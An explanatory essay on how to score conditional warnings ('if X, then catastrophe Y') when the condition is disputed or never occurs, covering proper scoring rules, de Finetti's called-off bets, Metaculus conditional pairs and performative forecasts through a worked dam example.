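# Scoring conditional warnings when the condition is disputed or never occurs

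## What does a conditional warning claim, and what is needed to score it?

A conditional warning is a forecast of the form "if X happens, catastrophe Y will follow". X is the condition, which logicians call the antecedent, and Y is the outcome. Engineers give such warnings about structures, epidemiologists about uncontrolled outbreaks, climate scientists about emissions, and some researchers about advanced artificial intelligence.

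An ordinary forecast can be scored once the outcome is known. If a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, a formula combines that probability with whether it rained to produce a score. A conditional warning can go unscored in ways that a rain forecast cannot. People act on warnings, so the condition may never occur, and then nobody sees what would have followed. Or something may happen that the warner counts as the condition and the critic does not. Whether anyone can still hold either of them to account depends on what the warning originally claimed.

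Suppose an engineer says of an ageing dam, "if the dam is raised without a new spillway, it will fail within ten years". (A spillway is the channel that carries floodwater safely past a dam.) Let X be the owners raising the dam without a new spillway, and let Y be the dam failing within ten years of a fixed date, so that Y is defined even if the owners leave the dam alone. Few engineers mean "it will fail" literally, as a probability of 1. When asked for a number, this engineer estimates the probability of failure given X, written P(Y|X), at 0.3. A critic estimates it at 0.01.

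### Four ways the story can end

| Do the owners raise the dam without a new spillway? | Does it fail within ten years? | What the case tells an observer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Strong evidence for the warner |
| Yes | No | Weak evidence for the critic |
| No | Yes | No direct test; the dam was weak, perhaps with or without the raising |
| No | No | No direct test; a heeded warning and a false alarm look alike |

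If the dam is raised, its failure is much stronger evidence than its survival. Failure is thirty times as likely on the warner's figure as on the critic's (0.3 against 0.01), so it should move a neutral observer a long way towards the warner's view. Ten years without a failure are only about 1.4 times as likely on the critic's figure as on the warner's (0.99 against 0.7), because the warner also thought survival more likely than failure.

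If the owners do nothing, or raise the dam and build the spillway as well, X is false and the warning can't be tested directly. There may still be indirect evidence. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001), a speaker warns a companion not to enter a building because anyone who goes in will get hurt. The companion stays outside, and the roof falls in. Although the condition never occurred, both now know nearly everything they need to judge the warning. Evidence from the dam would be harder to interpret. If the dam fails without being raised, that fits the warner's view that it was fragile, but it also suggests that the missing spillway was not the whole problem.

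### Turning a probability into a score

The two most common scores both compare a stated probability with what happened. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted to stop some weather forecasters from "playing the system" by choosing forecasts to improve their marks rather than to predict the weather. He therefore penalised the squared gap between forecast and event. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, give the modern form of the Brier score as (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Brier's own version added the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, so it ran from 0 to 2. If the owners raise the dam and it fails, the warner's score is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 and the critic's is (0.01 − 1)² ≈ 0.98.

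The logarithmic score, where lower is better, is −ln of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. If the raised dam fails, the warner scores −ln 0.3 = 1.20 and the critic scores −ln 0.01 = 4.61. If it stands, they score 0.36 and 0.01. Among public forecasting platforms, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

The choice between the Brier and logarithmic scores matters for catastrophes because the disputed probabilities are often small. If the dam failed, having said 0.001 instead of 0.01 would raise a critic's Brier penalty only from 0.980 to 0.998, but would raise the logarithmic penalty from 4.6 to 6.9.

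Both scores are strictly proper: a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating a sincere belief, and any other statement does worse. The Brier case takes two lines of algebra. Suppose the engineer believes q and states p. The expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The engineer's stated probability doesn't affect the last term, and the squared term is zero only when p equals q. With q = 0.3, the average penalty is 0.21 for honestly stating 0.3 and 0.294 for repeating the critic's 0.01. The logarithmic penalty is also lowest at p = q, averaging 0.61 for the honest answer and 1.39 for the critic's.

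Many natural-looking rules lack this property. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule that awards the probability placed on the correct answer. Under that rule, someone who knows that a fair die has a one-in-six chance of showing a six will do better on average by saying 5 per cent. An engineer who sincerely puts the risk to the dam at 30 per cent but reports p expects a score of 0.3p + 0.7(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0, so the engineer would do best to report no risk at all.

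A proper score from a single case is still weak evidence of who forecast better. If the warner's 0.3 is exactly right, the raised dam will stand seven times in ten, and each time the critic will get the better score. The warner's advantage shows reliably only in an average over many forecasts, and warnings of catastrophe are seldom numerous enough for that.

### What "if" may mean

Both formulas need a probability, but the word "if" leaves open what it is a probability of. Logic textbooks start with the material conditional, which is false only when X happens and Y does not, and true otherwise. Oddly, this makes the warning "if you touch that wire, you will get an electric shock" true whenever the person keeps away from the wire, whether it was live or dead.

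Suppose the warner and the critic both put P(X), the probability that the owners go ahead, at 0.02. If the warning is read as a material conditional, its probability is 1 − P(X)(1 − P(Y|X)). That is 1 − 0.02 × 0.7 = 0.986 for the warner and 1 − 0.02 × 0.99 = 0.980 for the critic. They differ thirtyfold about the danger, 0.3 against 0.01, but only by about half a percentage point about the conditional. On this reading, the warner must also be even surer of the opposite claim, "if the dam is raised without a new spillway, it will not fail". That claim is false only if the owners raise the dam and it fails, which the warner thinks has a chance of 0.006, so its probability is 0.994. A platform that graded warnings this way would give nearly full marks to anyone who issued a warning with an unlikely condition, and to anyone who denied that warning.

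Conditional probability represents the disagreement better. The philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested in 1929 that two people arguing over an "if" add the condition hypothetically to what they know and then argue about the outcome on that basis. The probability of Y given X, written P(Y|X), is P(X and Y) divided by P(X). The warner's figure is 0.006/0.02 = 0.3 and the critic's is 0.0002/0.02 = 0.01. Dividing by P(X) cancels out the small chance that the owners go ahead, so the full disagreement about the dam is visible again.

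A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if X had occurred, when X did not. In everyday talk, "if they raise the dam, it will fail" becomes the counterfactual "if they had raised the dam, it would have failed" once the chance to raise it has passed. However, a counterfactual doesn't always follow from the matching indicative conditional. Anyone who accepts that Kennedy was killed must accept that if Oswald didn't kill him, someone else did, but need not accept that if Oswald hadn't killed him, someone else would have.

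Suppose the warner's 0.3 for the dam came entirely from a 30 per cent chance of a flood that would overtop a raised dam with no new spillway. The owners don't raise the dam, and no such flood comes in the next ten years. The warner should now concede that the dam would have stood if raised, but can still correctly say that 0.3 was the right figure at the time. Edgington (2008), in *Counterfactuals*, argues that sentences like "the dam would have stood" should also be understood as judgements under a supposition. If so, the warner makes the same kind of judgement both times, but knows more the second time.

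A conditional warning can also be read causally, as a claim about what would follow if someone made X happen. Causal modelers write this as P(Y|do(X)), where "do" means that someone sets X from outside. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses this notation for forecasts that influence events. P(Y|do(X)) can differ from P(Y|X) because an owner's choice to skip the spillway is itself informative.

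Suppose one owner in five is careless, and 9 per cent of careless owners skip it, against 0.25 per cent of careful ones. P(X) is again 0.02, and nine in ten of those who skip it are careless. Suppose also that a dam raised this way fails 32 per cent of the time under a careless owner and 12 per cent under a careful one. Then P(Y|X) is 0.9 × 0.32 + 0.1 × 0.12 = 0.30. If a ministry orders a dam raised this way regardless of who owns it, the probability of failure is 0.2 × 0.32 + 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.16. An observer predicting whether a dam will fail needs the first figure, while a ministry deciding whether to give the order needs the second. The difference matters in practice when people use market prices to choose a policy.

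### The bet that is off if the condition fails

The standard way to score a conditional forecast comes from Bruno de Finetti. *Discovering Early de Finetti's Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals* (Baratgin, 2021) translates a typescript of September 1928 in which de Finetti considers a bet that a coin, if thrown, will show heads. A bettor who never throws the coin cannot claim to have won, although the material conditional is true because the coin was not thrown. In lectures at Trieste four years later, he used a football bet that is void if the match ends in a draw.

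De Finetti concluded that a conditional needs three values. In the version he presented in Paris in 1935, a conditional is true if the condition and the outcome both hold, false if the condition holds and the outcome does not, and null if the condition does not hold. *De Finettian Logics of Indicative Conditionals Part I* (Égré, Rossi and Sprenger, 2020) quotes this version in full. A bet that the dam will fail if raised wins if the owners raise it and it fails, loses if they raise it and it stands, and is refunded if they don't raise it.

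The fair price of such a bet is the conditional probability. De Finetti (1937) argues in *La prévision* that any other price exposes the bettor to a certain loss. Suppose an engineer will trade at 0.02 on a ticket that pays 1 if the owners raise the dam, and at 0.3 on the called-off bet that it fails if raised. A ticket that pays 1 if they raise the dam and it fails should then be priced at 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006, but the engineer offers 0.01 for it. A counterparty sells the engineer that ticket for 0.01, takes the called-off bet on failure at 0.3, and spends 0.006 on three tenths of a ticket on the raising. If the owners do nothing, the counterparty keeps 0.01 − 0.006 = 0.004. If they raise the dam and it stands, the counterparty also keeps 0.004, because the 0.3 lost on the called-off bet is offset by the 0.3 collected on the raising. If they raise it and it fails, the counterparty pays out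 1 but gains 0.7 on the called-off bet and collects 0.3 on the raising, which again leaves 0.004.

De Finetti came to prefer scoring to betting as a way to elicit beliefs, because a bettor may adjust a price after guessing what the opponent thinks. *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, sets out his rule for a forecast of Y given a condition X. The penalty is the squared error if X occurs and zero if it does not, so the expected penalty is P(X) times the expected penalty given X. As long as the forecast does not itself affect whether X occurs, the same stated P(Y|X) minimises both expected penalties, and the forecaster still does best by reporting it honestly. Schervish and colleagues also extend the link between bets and scores from squared error to a wide class of strictly proper rules.

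The method owes much of its standing to that result, which lets a platform take any proper score, void the question when the condition fails, and keep the incentive to be truthful. Another reason is that, as the philosopher David Lewis proved in 1976, no proposition outside trivial cases has a probability equal to P(Y|X) under every possible set of beliefs. So nobody can rephrase the dam warning as an ordinary yes-or-no question that always has the right probability, and the question needs a third possible result besides yes and no.

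The treatment also fits ordinary judgement fairly well. Égré and colleagues describe experiments in which Baratgin and two co-workers asked people to call conditional sentences true, false or neither. De Finetti's table matched the answers better than its rivals did. Some cases are awkward, such as "if Mary is in Paris, then Mary is in France". Most people would call this true even when Mary is in Berlin, but de Finetti's table makes it null. Égré and colleagues reply that people who call it true mean that it deserves full assent, since the conditional probability is 1. That seems reasonable, and it implies that a conditional can deserve belief or disbelief even when the bet on it is void. A warning about a dam that nobody raised can therefore deserve either.

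### A condition that fails, and a condition in dispute

If the owners publicly cancel the project, everyone agrees that X is false. The bet is called off and both sides get their stakes back. No ruling can supply the missing observation, because no dam of the kind the engineer described was ever built, so the engineer gets the same score whether the warning was right or badly wrong. If everybody is certain in advance that X will not happen, the formula for P(Y|X) is undefined because it divides by zero, and the expected penalty is zero whatever the forecaster says.

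Scoring is also difficult when the parties dispute whether the condition was met. Suppose the engineer had said "without an adequate spillway". The owners raise the dam and build a small spillway, and six years later the dam fails. The warner says the spillway was inadequate, so the condition was met and the forecast did well. The critic says the spillway met the regulations, so the forecast should not be scored. Scoring it would give the warner a lead of 0.49 on the Brier score. Had the dam stood, the incentives would be reversed. The critic would want the forecast scored, and the warner could avoid a small defeat by conceding that the spillway was adequate.

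The worst case is when "adequate" comes to mean "enough to keep the dam standing". The spillway then counts as inadequate whenever the dam fails and adequate whenever it survives, so no outcome can prove the warning wrong, and it no longer forecasts anything. To prevent this, the warner and the critic need to agree, before the water rises, on a test of adequacy that does not depend on whether the dam survives, such as the size of flood the spillway can pass.

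Even a measurable threshold leaves room for argument, because adding a detail to a condition can greatly change the probability. A match will very likely light if someone strikes it, but very likely won't if someone dips it in water first. If the owners raise the dam, skip the spillway and then keep the reservoir half empty, X has occurred as written, but the engineer may fairly object that the 0.3 was for a dam in normal use. Normal use is a background assumption, a further condition under which the engineer meant the forecast to hold, and the critic may fairly ask why the engineer didn't state it earlier.

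## What happens to the score when the condition never occurs?

If the owners cancel the project, there is no need to argue about what counts as normal use of the reservoir. De Finetti would call the bet off, and forecasting platforms similarly leave the forecast unscored. In theory, forecasters still get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. But when the condition is unlikely, exaggerating barely lowers that expected score, and the scored warnings may be a poor guide to the unscored ones.

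### Two forecasts, one score

Metaculus (2023) introduced the conditional pair for questions with an "if" in them. Each pair combines two yes-or-no questions already on the site, a parent question that supplies the condition and a child question that supplies the outcome. Forecasters give two probabilities for the child, one assuming that the parent resolves Yes and one assuming that it resolves No. When the parent resolves, the platform drops the forecast for the branch that did not occur. When the child resolves, the platform scores the remaining forecast like any other.

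In the launch example, the parent was whether Microsoft's search engine Bing would have 5 per cent of the market by March 2024. The child was whether Alphabet, which owns Google, would be worth less than $1 trillion by 2025. The community put the chance of Alphabet's decline at 56 per cent if Bing reached 5 per cent and at 44 per cent if it did not. Suppose Bing falls short and Alphabet declines. The 44 per cent forecast receives a Brier penalty of (0.44 − 1)² = 0.31. The 56 per cent forecast gets no score, because nobody saw what would have happened to Alphabet if Bing had reached 5 per cent.

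The format shows disagreements that separate questions hide. Two forecasters may both give Bing an even chance and put the overall probability of Alphabet's decline at 50 per cent. One may agree with the community that the probability is 56 per cent if the Bing condition is met and 44 per cent if it isn't, while the other says 70 and 30 and so thinks Bing matters far more.

People were asking questions in pairs before Metaculus had a format for it. Ahead of the 2020 US election, amanda@ought posted several pairs in *Possible Worlds Series* on behalf of the research organisation Ought. One pair was about how many Americans would die of Covid-19 in 2021 if researchers did, or did not, run a human challenge trial (a study that deliberately infects volunteers) by early February 2021. The post argued that every decision rests on an implicit conditional forecast, and that comparing the two answers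 gives some information about a decision's effect, even if cause is hard to disentangle.

The difference between the two answers is also what a warning's audience most wants to know, and no single pair of answers can test it. Suppose the engineer puts the risk of failure at 0.3 if the owners raise the dam without a spillway and at 0.02 if they don't. If they leave it alone, only the 0.02 is scored. That score is some evidence of how well the engineer knows the dam, but very little evidence of what raising it would have done.

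### Annulled and ambiguous results

Metaculus doesn't score questions that end without an answer, and since April 2023 it has given them one of two labels. "Ambiguous" means nobody can establish what happened, perhaps because reports conflict or the expected source of data has disappeared. "Annulled" means the facts are clear but the question doesn't fit them, perhaps because its author left a case out, events overturned an assumption behind it, or its condition never occurred.

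In the platform's example of the rule, the parent question is whether it rains today and the child question is whether it rains tomorrow. It rains today, so the site immediately annuls the "if no" forecast. The next day is dry, so the "if yes" forecast resolves No and is scored as usual.

Under these rules, a cancelled dam project would lead to an annulment. A raised dam with a half-empty reservoir might too, if the administrators decided that the question assumed normal use. If nobody could find out whether the owners had built a spillway, the parent would be ambiguous, and presumably neither branch could count. In each case the engineer would have no score, and someone looking only at the scores could not tell whether the warning went untested or was badly worded.

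Another reason that Metaculus gives for annulling a question is that it has a clear route to Yes but none to No. The only realistic results are then Yes and Annulled, so a forecaster who notices this should say 100 per cent whatever the real risk. A conditional warning can have a milder form of the same defect if people tend to discover the condition because of the catastrophe. Suppose a missing spillway always comes to light when a raised dam fails, but inspectors discover only a quarter of the missing spillways at raised dams that stand. An engineer who believes that the risk is 0.3 should expect failures to make up

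0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.25) = 0.63

of the cases that get a score. The best report under a proper rule is then 0.63 instead of 0.3. Voiding preserves the incentive for honesty only if the decision to void does not depend on the outcome.

### The Conditional Cup

In October 2023, *Metaculus Launches Conditional Cup to Explore Linked Forecasts* (christian, 2023) announced a tournament of conditional pairs, with two pairs at the start and a new one every week. Since only one branch of a pair can occur, at least half of the tournament's conditional forecasts would go unscored.

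Six of the Cup's pairs, each with between 18 and 95 forecasters, ended as follows. They are not a random sample.

| Condition | Outcome | Forecast if yes | Forecast if no | Did the outcome occur? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden announces drop-out before 15 July 2024 | A Democrat wins the 2024 presidential election | 48%, annulled | 39%, scored | No |
| Trump wins the 2024 presidential election | Bitcoin worth over $100,000 by 2025 | 24%, scored | 3%, annulled | Yes |
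| UN troops in Gaza | A named candidate wins the 2024 presidential election | 51%, annulled | 47%, scored | No |
| Taurus missiles for Ukraine in 2024 | Kerch Bridge, between Russia and Crimea, knocked out before 2025 | 8%, annulled | 2%, scored | No |
| Trump removed or blocked from a primary ballot | Trump becomes the Republican nominee | 98%, annulled | 99%, scored | Yes |
| AI wins a coding competition in 2024 | Frontier open-source AI | 20%, annulled | 20%, scored | Yes |

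Five of the six conditions never occurred, so their "if yes" forecasts never counted. In a conditional warning, the "if yes" forecast is the warning. The pair of forecasts about the Kerch Bridge is the closest to such a warning. Forecasters thought that German Taurus missiles would make the loss of the bridge four times as likely. Ukraine did not get the missiles and the bridge survived, so the 2 per cent "if no" forecast got a nearly perfect score and the claim about the missiles went untested.

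The six scored forecasts have an average Brier penalty of 0.265, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50 per cent. Six questions are far too few to judge a crowd's skill, and two surprises, bitcoin and open-source AI, account for three quarters of the total penalty.

The scoring of the Biden pair depended on when he withdrew. Joe Biden left the race on 21 July, a week too late to meet the condition, so Metaculus annulled the forecast conditional on an early withdrawal and scored the 39 per cent forecast conditional on no early withdrawal. The ruling follows the wording, which allowed for Biden to leave later. But anyone who read "if no" as "if Biden stays in the race" was scored on an election in which Kamala Harris ran instead and lost.

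### A proper score with almost nothing at stake

Suppose the engineer believes that the risk of failure is 0.3 but reports 0.9, perhaps to get the owners' attention. If they raise the dam, the exaggeration adds (0.9 − 0.3)² = 0.36 to the expected Brier penalty. If they don't, it adds nothing. Before anyone knows what the owners will do, the expected cost of exaggerating is

P(X) × (0.9 − 0.3)² = 0.36 × P(X).

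The engineer's expected penalty for overstating the conditional by 60 percentage points is 0.18 when P(X) is 0.5, but only 0.0072 when P(X) is 0.02. The smaller penalty is the same as for misstating an ordinary, unconditional forecast by about 8.5 points. The rule is still strictly proper, because 0.3 remains the single best report for any P(X) above zero, but strict propriety only guarantees that there is some expected penalty for misreporting, however small.

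The logarithmic score has the same weakness. Metaculus's Baseline score is a logarithmic score rescaled so that a forecast of 50 per cent earns 0 and a perfect forecast earns 100. A forecast of 90 per cent earns 85 points if the event happens and loses 232 if it does not. An engineer who believes 0.3 and reports 0.9 therefore expects to lose about 137 points if the owners go ahead, whereas reporting 0.3 honestly would gain about 12 on average. The difference of 149 points is a heavy penalty, but it falls to 3 points when multiplied by a P(X) of 0.02. For comparison, the median Baseline score on a yes-or-no question was 17 points as of November 2023.

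If the score is proper, a forecaster can't improve their expected score by exaggerating. Any gain would have to come from elsewhere, and it may not depend on the condition. A frightening number can bring press coverage or a consulting contract on the day the engineer publishes it, whether or not the owners ever raise the dam. If the engineer values such a benefit at more than 0.0072 Brier points, it outweighs the expected penalty.

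Critics can also understate a risk with little penalty. A consultant who privately believes 0.3 but tells the owners 0.01 expects to lose 0.29² × 0.02 = 0.0017, even less than the exaggerating engineer. Careful work also improves the expected score very little. If a month of surveying would move an engineer's forecast from a guess of 0.5 to a well-founded 0.3, the expected improvement is 0.2² × 0.02 = 0.0008. A forecaster who wants to climb a leaderboard would do better to spend the month on questions that are likely to be scored.

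If a forecaster gives the condition a probability of zero, neither penalties nor bets constrain the conditional forecast. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2014), in *Dominating countably many forecasts*, would let forecasters adopt further requirements for such cases if they do so explicitly.

All of this assumes that the forecast doesn't affect whether the owners go ahead. If it does, even the guarantee that an honest forecast earns the best expected score can fail.

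### Counting a failed condition as something else

A platform could avoid blank records by giving every warning a result. If the condition never occurs, it could count the warning as correct or as wrong. It could also ask for a forecast of the condition and score the two together. The table shows the best reports under each arrangement when the warner and the critic agree that P(X) is 0.02.

| What the platform does if the owners don't raise the dam | Best report for a warner who believes 0.3 | Best report for a critic who believes 0.01 |
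|---|---|---|
| Voids the forecast | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| Counts the warning as correct | 0.986 | 0.980 |
| Counts the warning as wrong | 0.006 | 0.0002 |
| Scores a joint forecast | 0.02 for X, 0.3 for Y given X | 0.02 for X, 0.01 for Y given X |

Counting the warning as correct when the condition never occurs amounts to scoring the material conditional. The scoring rule is still proper, but it scores the wrong event, and the warner and the critic give that event nearly the same probability. If they report their conditional probabilities anyway and the owners do nothing, the warner's penalty is 0.49 and the critic's is 0.98, so the warner scores better without any evidence about the dam.

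Counting the warning as wrong is a proper way to score the probability that the owners raise the dam and it fails, which is a different event. The best report is then P(X) × P(Y|X), which is tiny for both the warner and the critic. This rule is unfair to a warner whose advice the owners take. The warner who said 0.3 gets a penalty of 0.09 and the critic who said 0.01 gets 0.0001, although the warning may be the only reason the dam is safe. The rule suits someone who wants to know the overall probability of the disaster. It is close to useless for someone deciding whether to raise the dam, because the forecasts it rewards already include the small chance that the owners go ahead.

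The joint forecast is the most promising of the three. Each forecaster states both P(X) and P(Y|X), and together these fix the probabilities of three results: the owners don't raise the dam, they raise it and it fails, or they raise it and it stands. The platform applies the logarithmic score to whichever result occurs. Because P(X and Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X), and the logarithm of a product is a sum, the penalty splits into parts:

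- dam raised, and it fails: −ln P(X) − ln P(Y|X)
- dam raised, and it stands: −ln P(X) − ln(1 − P(Y|X))
- dam not raised: −ln(1 − P(X))

If the dam is raised and fails, the warner's penalty is 3.91 + 1.20 = 5.12 and the critic's is 3.91 + 4.61 = 8.52. Both penalties include 3.91 for having thought the raising unlikely. If the owners do nothing, both get a penalty of −ln 0.98 = 0.02. P(Y|X) does not appear in that formula, so the platform has graded only the forecast of the condition. Adding a forecast of what happens to an unraised dam would add a term to the last line, but that term would not contain P(Y|X) either.

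So the joint logarithmic score is an ordinary score for X plus a score for Y given X that is voided if X never occurs, and the expected penalty for exaggerating P(Y|X) shrinks with P(X) as before. A Metaculus user who forecasts both the parent and the "if yes" branch already faces much the same incentives. A joint forecast adds accountability for the condition. A warner who lets people think that the owners are about to go ahead has to put a probability on that. If the owners never do, the penalty is 0.69 for a forecast of 50 per cent, compared with 0.02 for a forecast of about 2 per cent.

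The chain rule works only for logarithms. Suppose the platform instead adds up the squared errors for the three results. An engineer who reports a 0.9 chance of failure instead of 0.3 shifts 0.012 of probability from "raised and stands" to "raised and fails". The expected penalty is 2 × 0.012² = 0.0003, twenty-five times smaller than under simple voiding, because it shrinks with the square of P(X). The score when the owners do nothing also depends slightly on how the forecaster divided the 0.02 between failure and survival, although nobody has learned anything about either. A platform that wants joint forecasts of unlikely conditions should use the logarithmic score.

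### Which warnings end up in the record

A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, so people look at averages. For conditional forecasts, the average includes only those whose conditions occurred, and these can differ from the rest in important ways.

One difference is that their conditions were more likely from the start. Dubrawski quotes a remark by Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of Metaculus, that about 30 per cent of the site's yes-or-no questions had historically resolved Yes. The figure is old and second-hand, but if parent questions were similar, some 70 per cent of "if yes" forecasts would be void. Aguirre's point was that the share had risen to 54 per cent since 1 March, and to 62 per cent on questions about the pandemic. Unusual conditions occur more often in turbulent times, so a record from such a period will also contain a different mix of warnings.

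An average score can hide exaggerated warnings. Suppose an engineer issues a hundred warnings and believes the risk is 0.3 in each case. For fifty of them, the condition has an 80 per cent chance of occurring, and the engineer honestly reports 0.3. For the other fifty, the condition has a 2 per cent chance of occurring, and the engineer reports 0.9. About forty-one warnings will get a score, and on average only one of these will be exaggerated. The average Brier penalty rises from 0.21 to about 0.22, which nobody would notice. If the conditions are independent, there is a 36 per cent chance that none of the exaggerated warnings gets a score.

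An honest record can also mislead when the condition occurs for reasons connected with the danger. Suppose an engineer gives each of a hundred dams a 0.3 probability of failing if its walls are raised. Half have hidden cracks and would fail half the time if raised, while the sound ones would fail one time in ten, so 0.3 is right on average. But the owners have private inspection reports, and only a tenth of those with cracked dams go ahead, against nine tenths of those with sound ones. Five cracked dams and forty-five sound ones are therefore raised, and about seven of the fifty, or 14 per cent, fail. Critics will call the engineer an alarmist for having said 30 per cent, yet 46 per cent of the fifty dams whose owners held back would have failed if raised.

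Strictly, the critics have a point, because P(Y|X) is 0.14 with these owners, and an engineer who understood them would have reported that. But 0.14 would be dangerous to apply to the dams left alone. The causal figure for raising all the dams is 0.3, and estimating it from the scored cases requires information about why the owners chose as they did.

Weighting can partly fix this. A platform can multiply a question's penalty by any positive number fixed in advance without changing the forecaster's best report, and Metaculus already gives some tournament questions different weights, usually because they are closely correlated with others. Multiplying each conditional penalty by 1/P(X) would mean that exaggerating from 0.3 to 0.9 again raises the average penalty by 0.36, however unlikely the condition. The few warnings that are scored would also represent the many similar ones that aren't.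 Weighting would not correct for the owners' private inspections, which make the raised dams different from the others even when P(X) looks the same to outsiders.

The weights also make the record very volatile. The multiplier is 50 when P(X) is 0.02, and 1,000 when it is 0.001. With a multiplier of 50, an honest forecast of 0.3 would add nothing to the score forty-nine times in fifty. In the remaining case, the penalty would be 4.5 if the dam stood and 24.5 if it failed, whereas an ordinary forecast can lose at most 1. One unlikely event could therefore decide a tournament. The method also requires someone to supply P(X).

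## Can honesty be rewarded when the warning helps decide whether the condition occurs?

Weighting a score by 1/P(X) requires the probability that the owners will raise the dam, which may depend on what the engineer tells them. An engineer who puts the risk at 30 per cent usually hopes that they will hold back, and if the warning persuades them, the condition never occurs. De Finetti's guarantee of honesty no longer holds when the warning can influence the condition in this way. There may be no correct forecast, and where there is one, a forecaster may score better under the usual rules by concealing it.

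### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Suppose the owners want a single number, the chance that the dam will fail within ten years. The engineer believes it is 0.3 if they raise the dam and 0.02 if they don't, and knows they will raise it only if the announced risk is below 0.1. If the engineer announces 0.02, they raise the dam and the risk becomes 0.3. If the engineer announces 0.3, they don't raise it and the risk is 0.02. Any other number would also be wrong, because the true risk is always either 0.3 or 0.02.

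When a forecast can influence the outcome, Boeken and colleagues define it as correct if it matches the probabilities that result from announcing it. In their example, officials impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above one half, and distancing always works. A forecast above one half leads to few cases and any other forecast leads to many, so no forecast can be correct.

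The forecaster can avoid the problem by giving two numbers, a 100 per cent chance of many cases without distancing and a zero chance with it. The officials choose distancing, cases stay low, and both numbers were correct. This works because the forecast affects cases only by changing what the officials do. Boeken and colleagues prove that, for a forecaster who knows only which things influence which, this is exactly the condition that guarantees a correct forecast exists.

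The separation can fail for the dam. Owners who hear a frightening warning might raise the dam anyway but keep the reservoir low. The risk if the dam is raised would then depend on what the engineer said. The engineer can fix this by adding the water level to the condition. Stating background assumptions therefore helps make the forecast well defined, as well as preventing arguments later.

Boeken and colleagues call a conditional forecast observationally correct if it gives the right probability of the outcome under every condition that still has some chance of occurring once the forecast is public. They call it counterfactually correct if it does so for every condition that then has no chance of occurring. In the Covid example, the figure for distancing has to be observationally correct and the figure for no distancing counterfactually correct.

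The forecast helps determine which conditions people will observe. An engineer could say the risk is 0.99 if the owners raise the dam and 0.02 if they don't. If the warning is certain to stop them and the 0.02 is accurate, the forecast is observationally correct, even if the 0.99 is absurd.

### Why a forecaster may prefer the worse option

A forecaster may know the correct forecast and still have no reason to report it. The computer scientists Othman and Sandholm showed this in 2010 with a choice between two options, the first with a 0.5 chance of success and the second with a 0.25 chance. The decision maker takes whichever option has the higher forecast, and the forecaster, who knows the true chances, gets a score only for that option.

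Othman and Sandholm used the logarithmic score, and *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats their calculation. Boeken and colleagues give a version with the Brier score. Both versions put a minus sign in front of the penalty, so higher scores are better.

| Forecasts for the two options | Option taken | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.25 (honest) | First | −0.25 | −0.69 |
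| 0.2 and 0.25 (first understated) | Second | −0.19 | −0.56 |

Under the Brier score, an honest forecast has an expected score of −(0.5 × 0.5² + 0.5 × 0.5²) = −0.25. Understating the better option raises the expected score to −(0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25²) = −0.1875, because the second option is then chosen and only its forecast, which is accurate, gets tested.

The expected Brier penalty is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). In an ordinary forecast, the stated probability p affects only the first term. Here p also affects which option the decision maker takes, and so which q appears in the second term. That term is largest when q is one half and smallest when q is near 0 or 1, so the forecaster gains by steering the decision towards the more predictable option.

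This can reward a false alarm. Suppose the engineer believes the risk is 0.05 if the owners raise the dam and 0.02 if they don't. The owners will raise it only if the stated risk of doing so is below 0.1. An honest engineer expects a penalty of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. An engineer who says 0.3 instead stops the project and expects a penalty of 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196.

The same incentive can lead a forecaster to steer people towards disaster. Suppose another dam has a 0.99 chance of failing if raised and 0.3 if left alone, and its owners pick whichever option has the lower stated risk. A forecaster who cares only about the score could honestly report 0.99 for raising the dam but claim that it is certain to fail if left alone. The owners would then raise it, and the forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.0099 instead of the 0.21 expected from reporting both risks honestly.

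### Why no ordinary score can fix this

Changing the scoring formula does not solve the problem when the decision rule is deterministic, meaning that the same forecasts always lead to the same choice. Under such a rule, no score based on the whole report, the option taken and its outcome can make honesty about every option strictly better than every other way of reporting.

1. Find two reports that lead to the same choice and differ only about the option not taken. In the example, these could be 0.5 and 0.25, and 0.5 and 0.2. Both lead to the first option.
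2. Imagine that Anna believes the first of these reports and Ben believes the second. They agree about the first option and disagree only about the second.
3. Whichever of them submits Anna's report, the decision maker takes the first option. Since they agree about how it will turn out, they expect the same score from that report. Call it a. They also expect the same score, b, from Ben's report.
4. If honesty is strictly best for Anna, a must be greater than b. If it is strictly best for Ben, b must be greater than a. Both cannot be true.

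The first step works for any deterministic rule. With three possible probabilities for each of two options, there are nine possible reports. If no two reports led to the same choice and gave the chosen option the same probability, the rule could choose each option after at most three reports, one for each of that option's probabilities. At least three reports would then lead to no choice, but the rule must choose an option after every report.

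This proof shows only that some forecasters have no strict reason to be honest about the option not taken. Othman and Sandholm also studied the natural rule of taking the option with the best forecast. They proved that under this rule, a score that treats all outcomes alike, regardless of which ones the decision maker prefers, cannot even guarantee that the decision maker takes the best option and hears the truth about it.

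Boeken and colleagues drop the assumption that the decision maker follows any particular rule. They prove that no ordinary score of the Brier or logarithmic kind guarantees even observational correctness across all the ways a forecast might influence a condition. This is because a slightly wrong forecast of something predictable can score better than a perfect forecast of something unpredictable.

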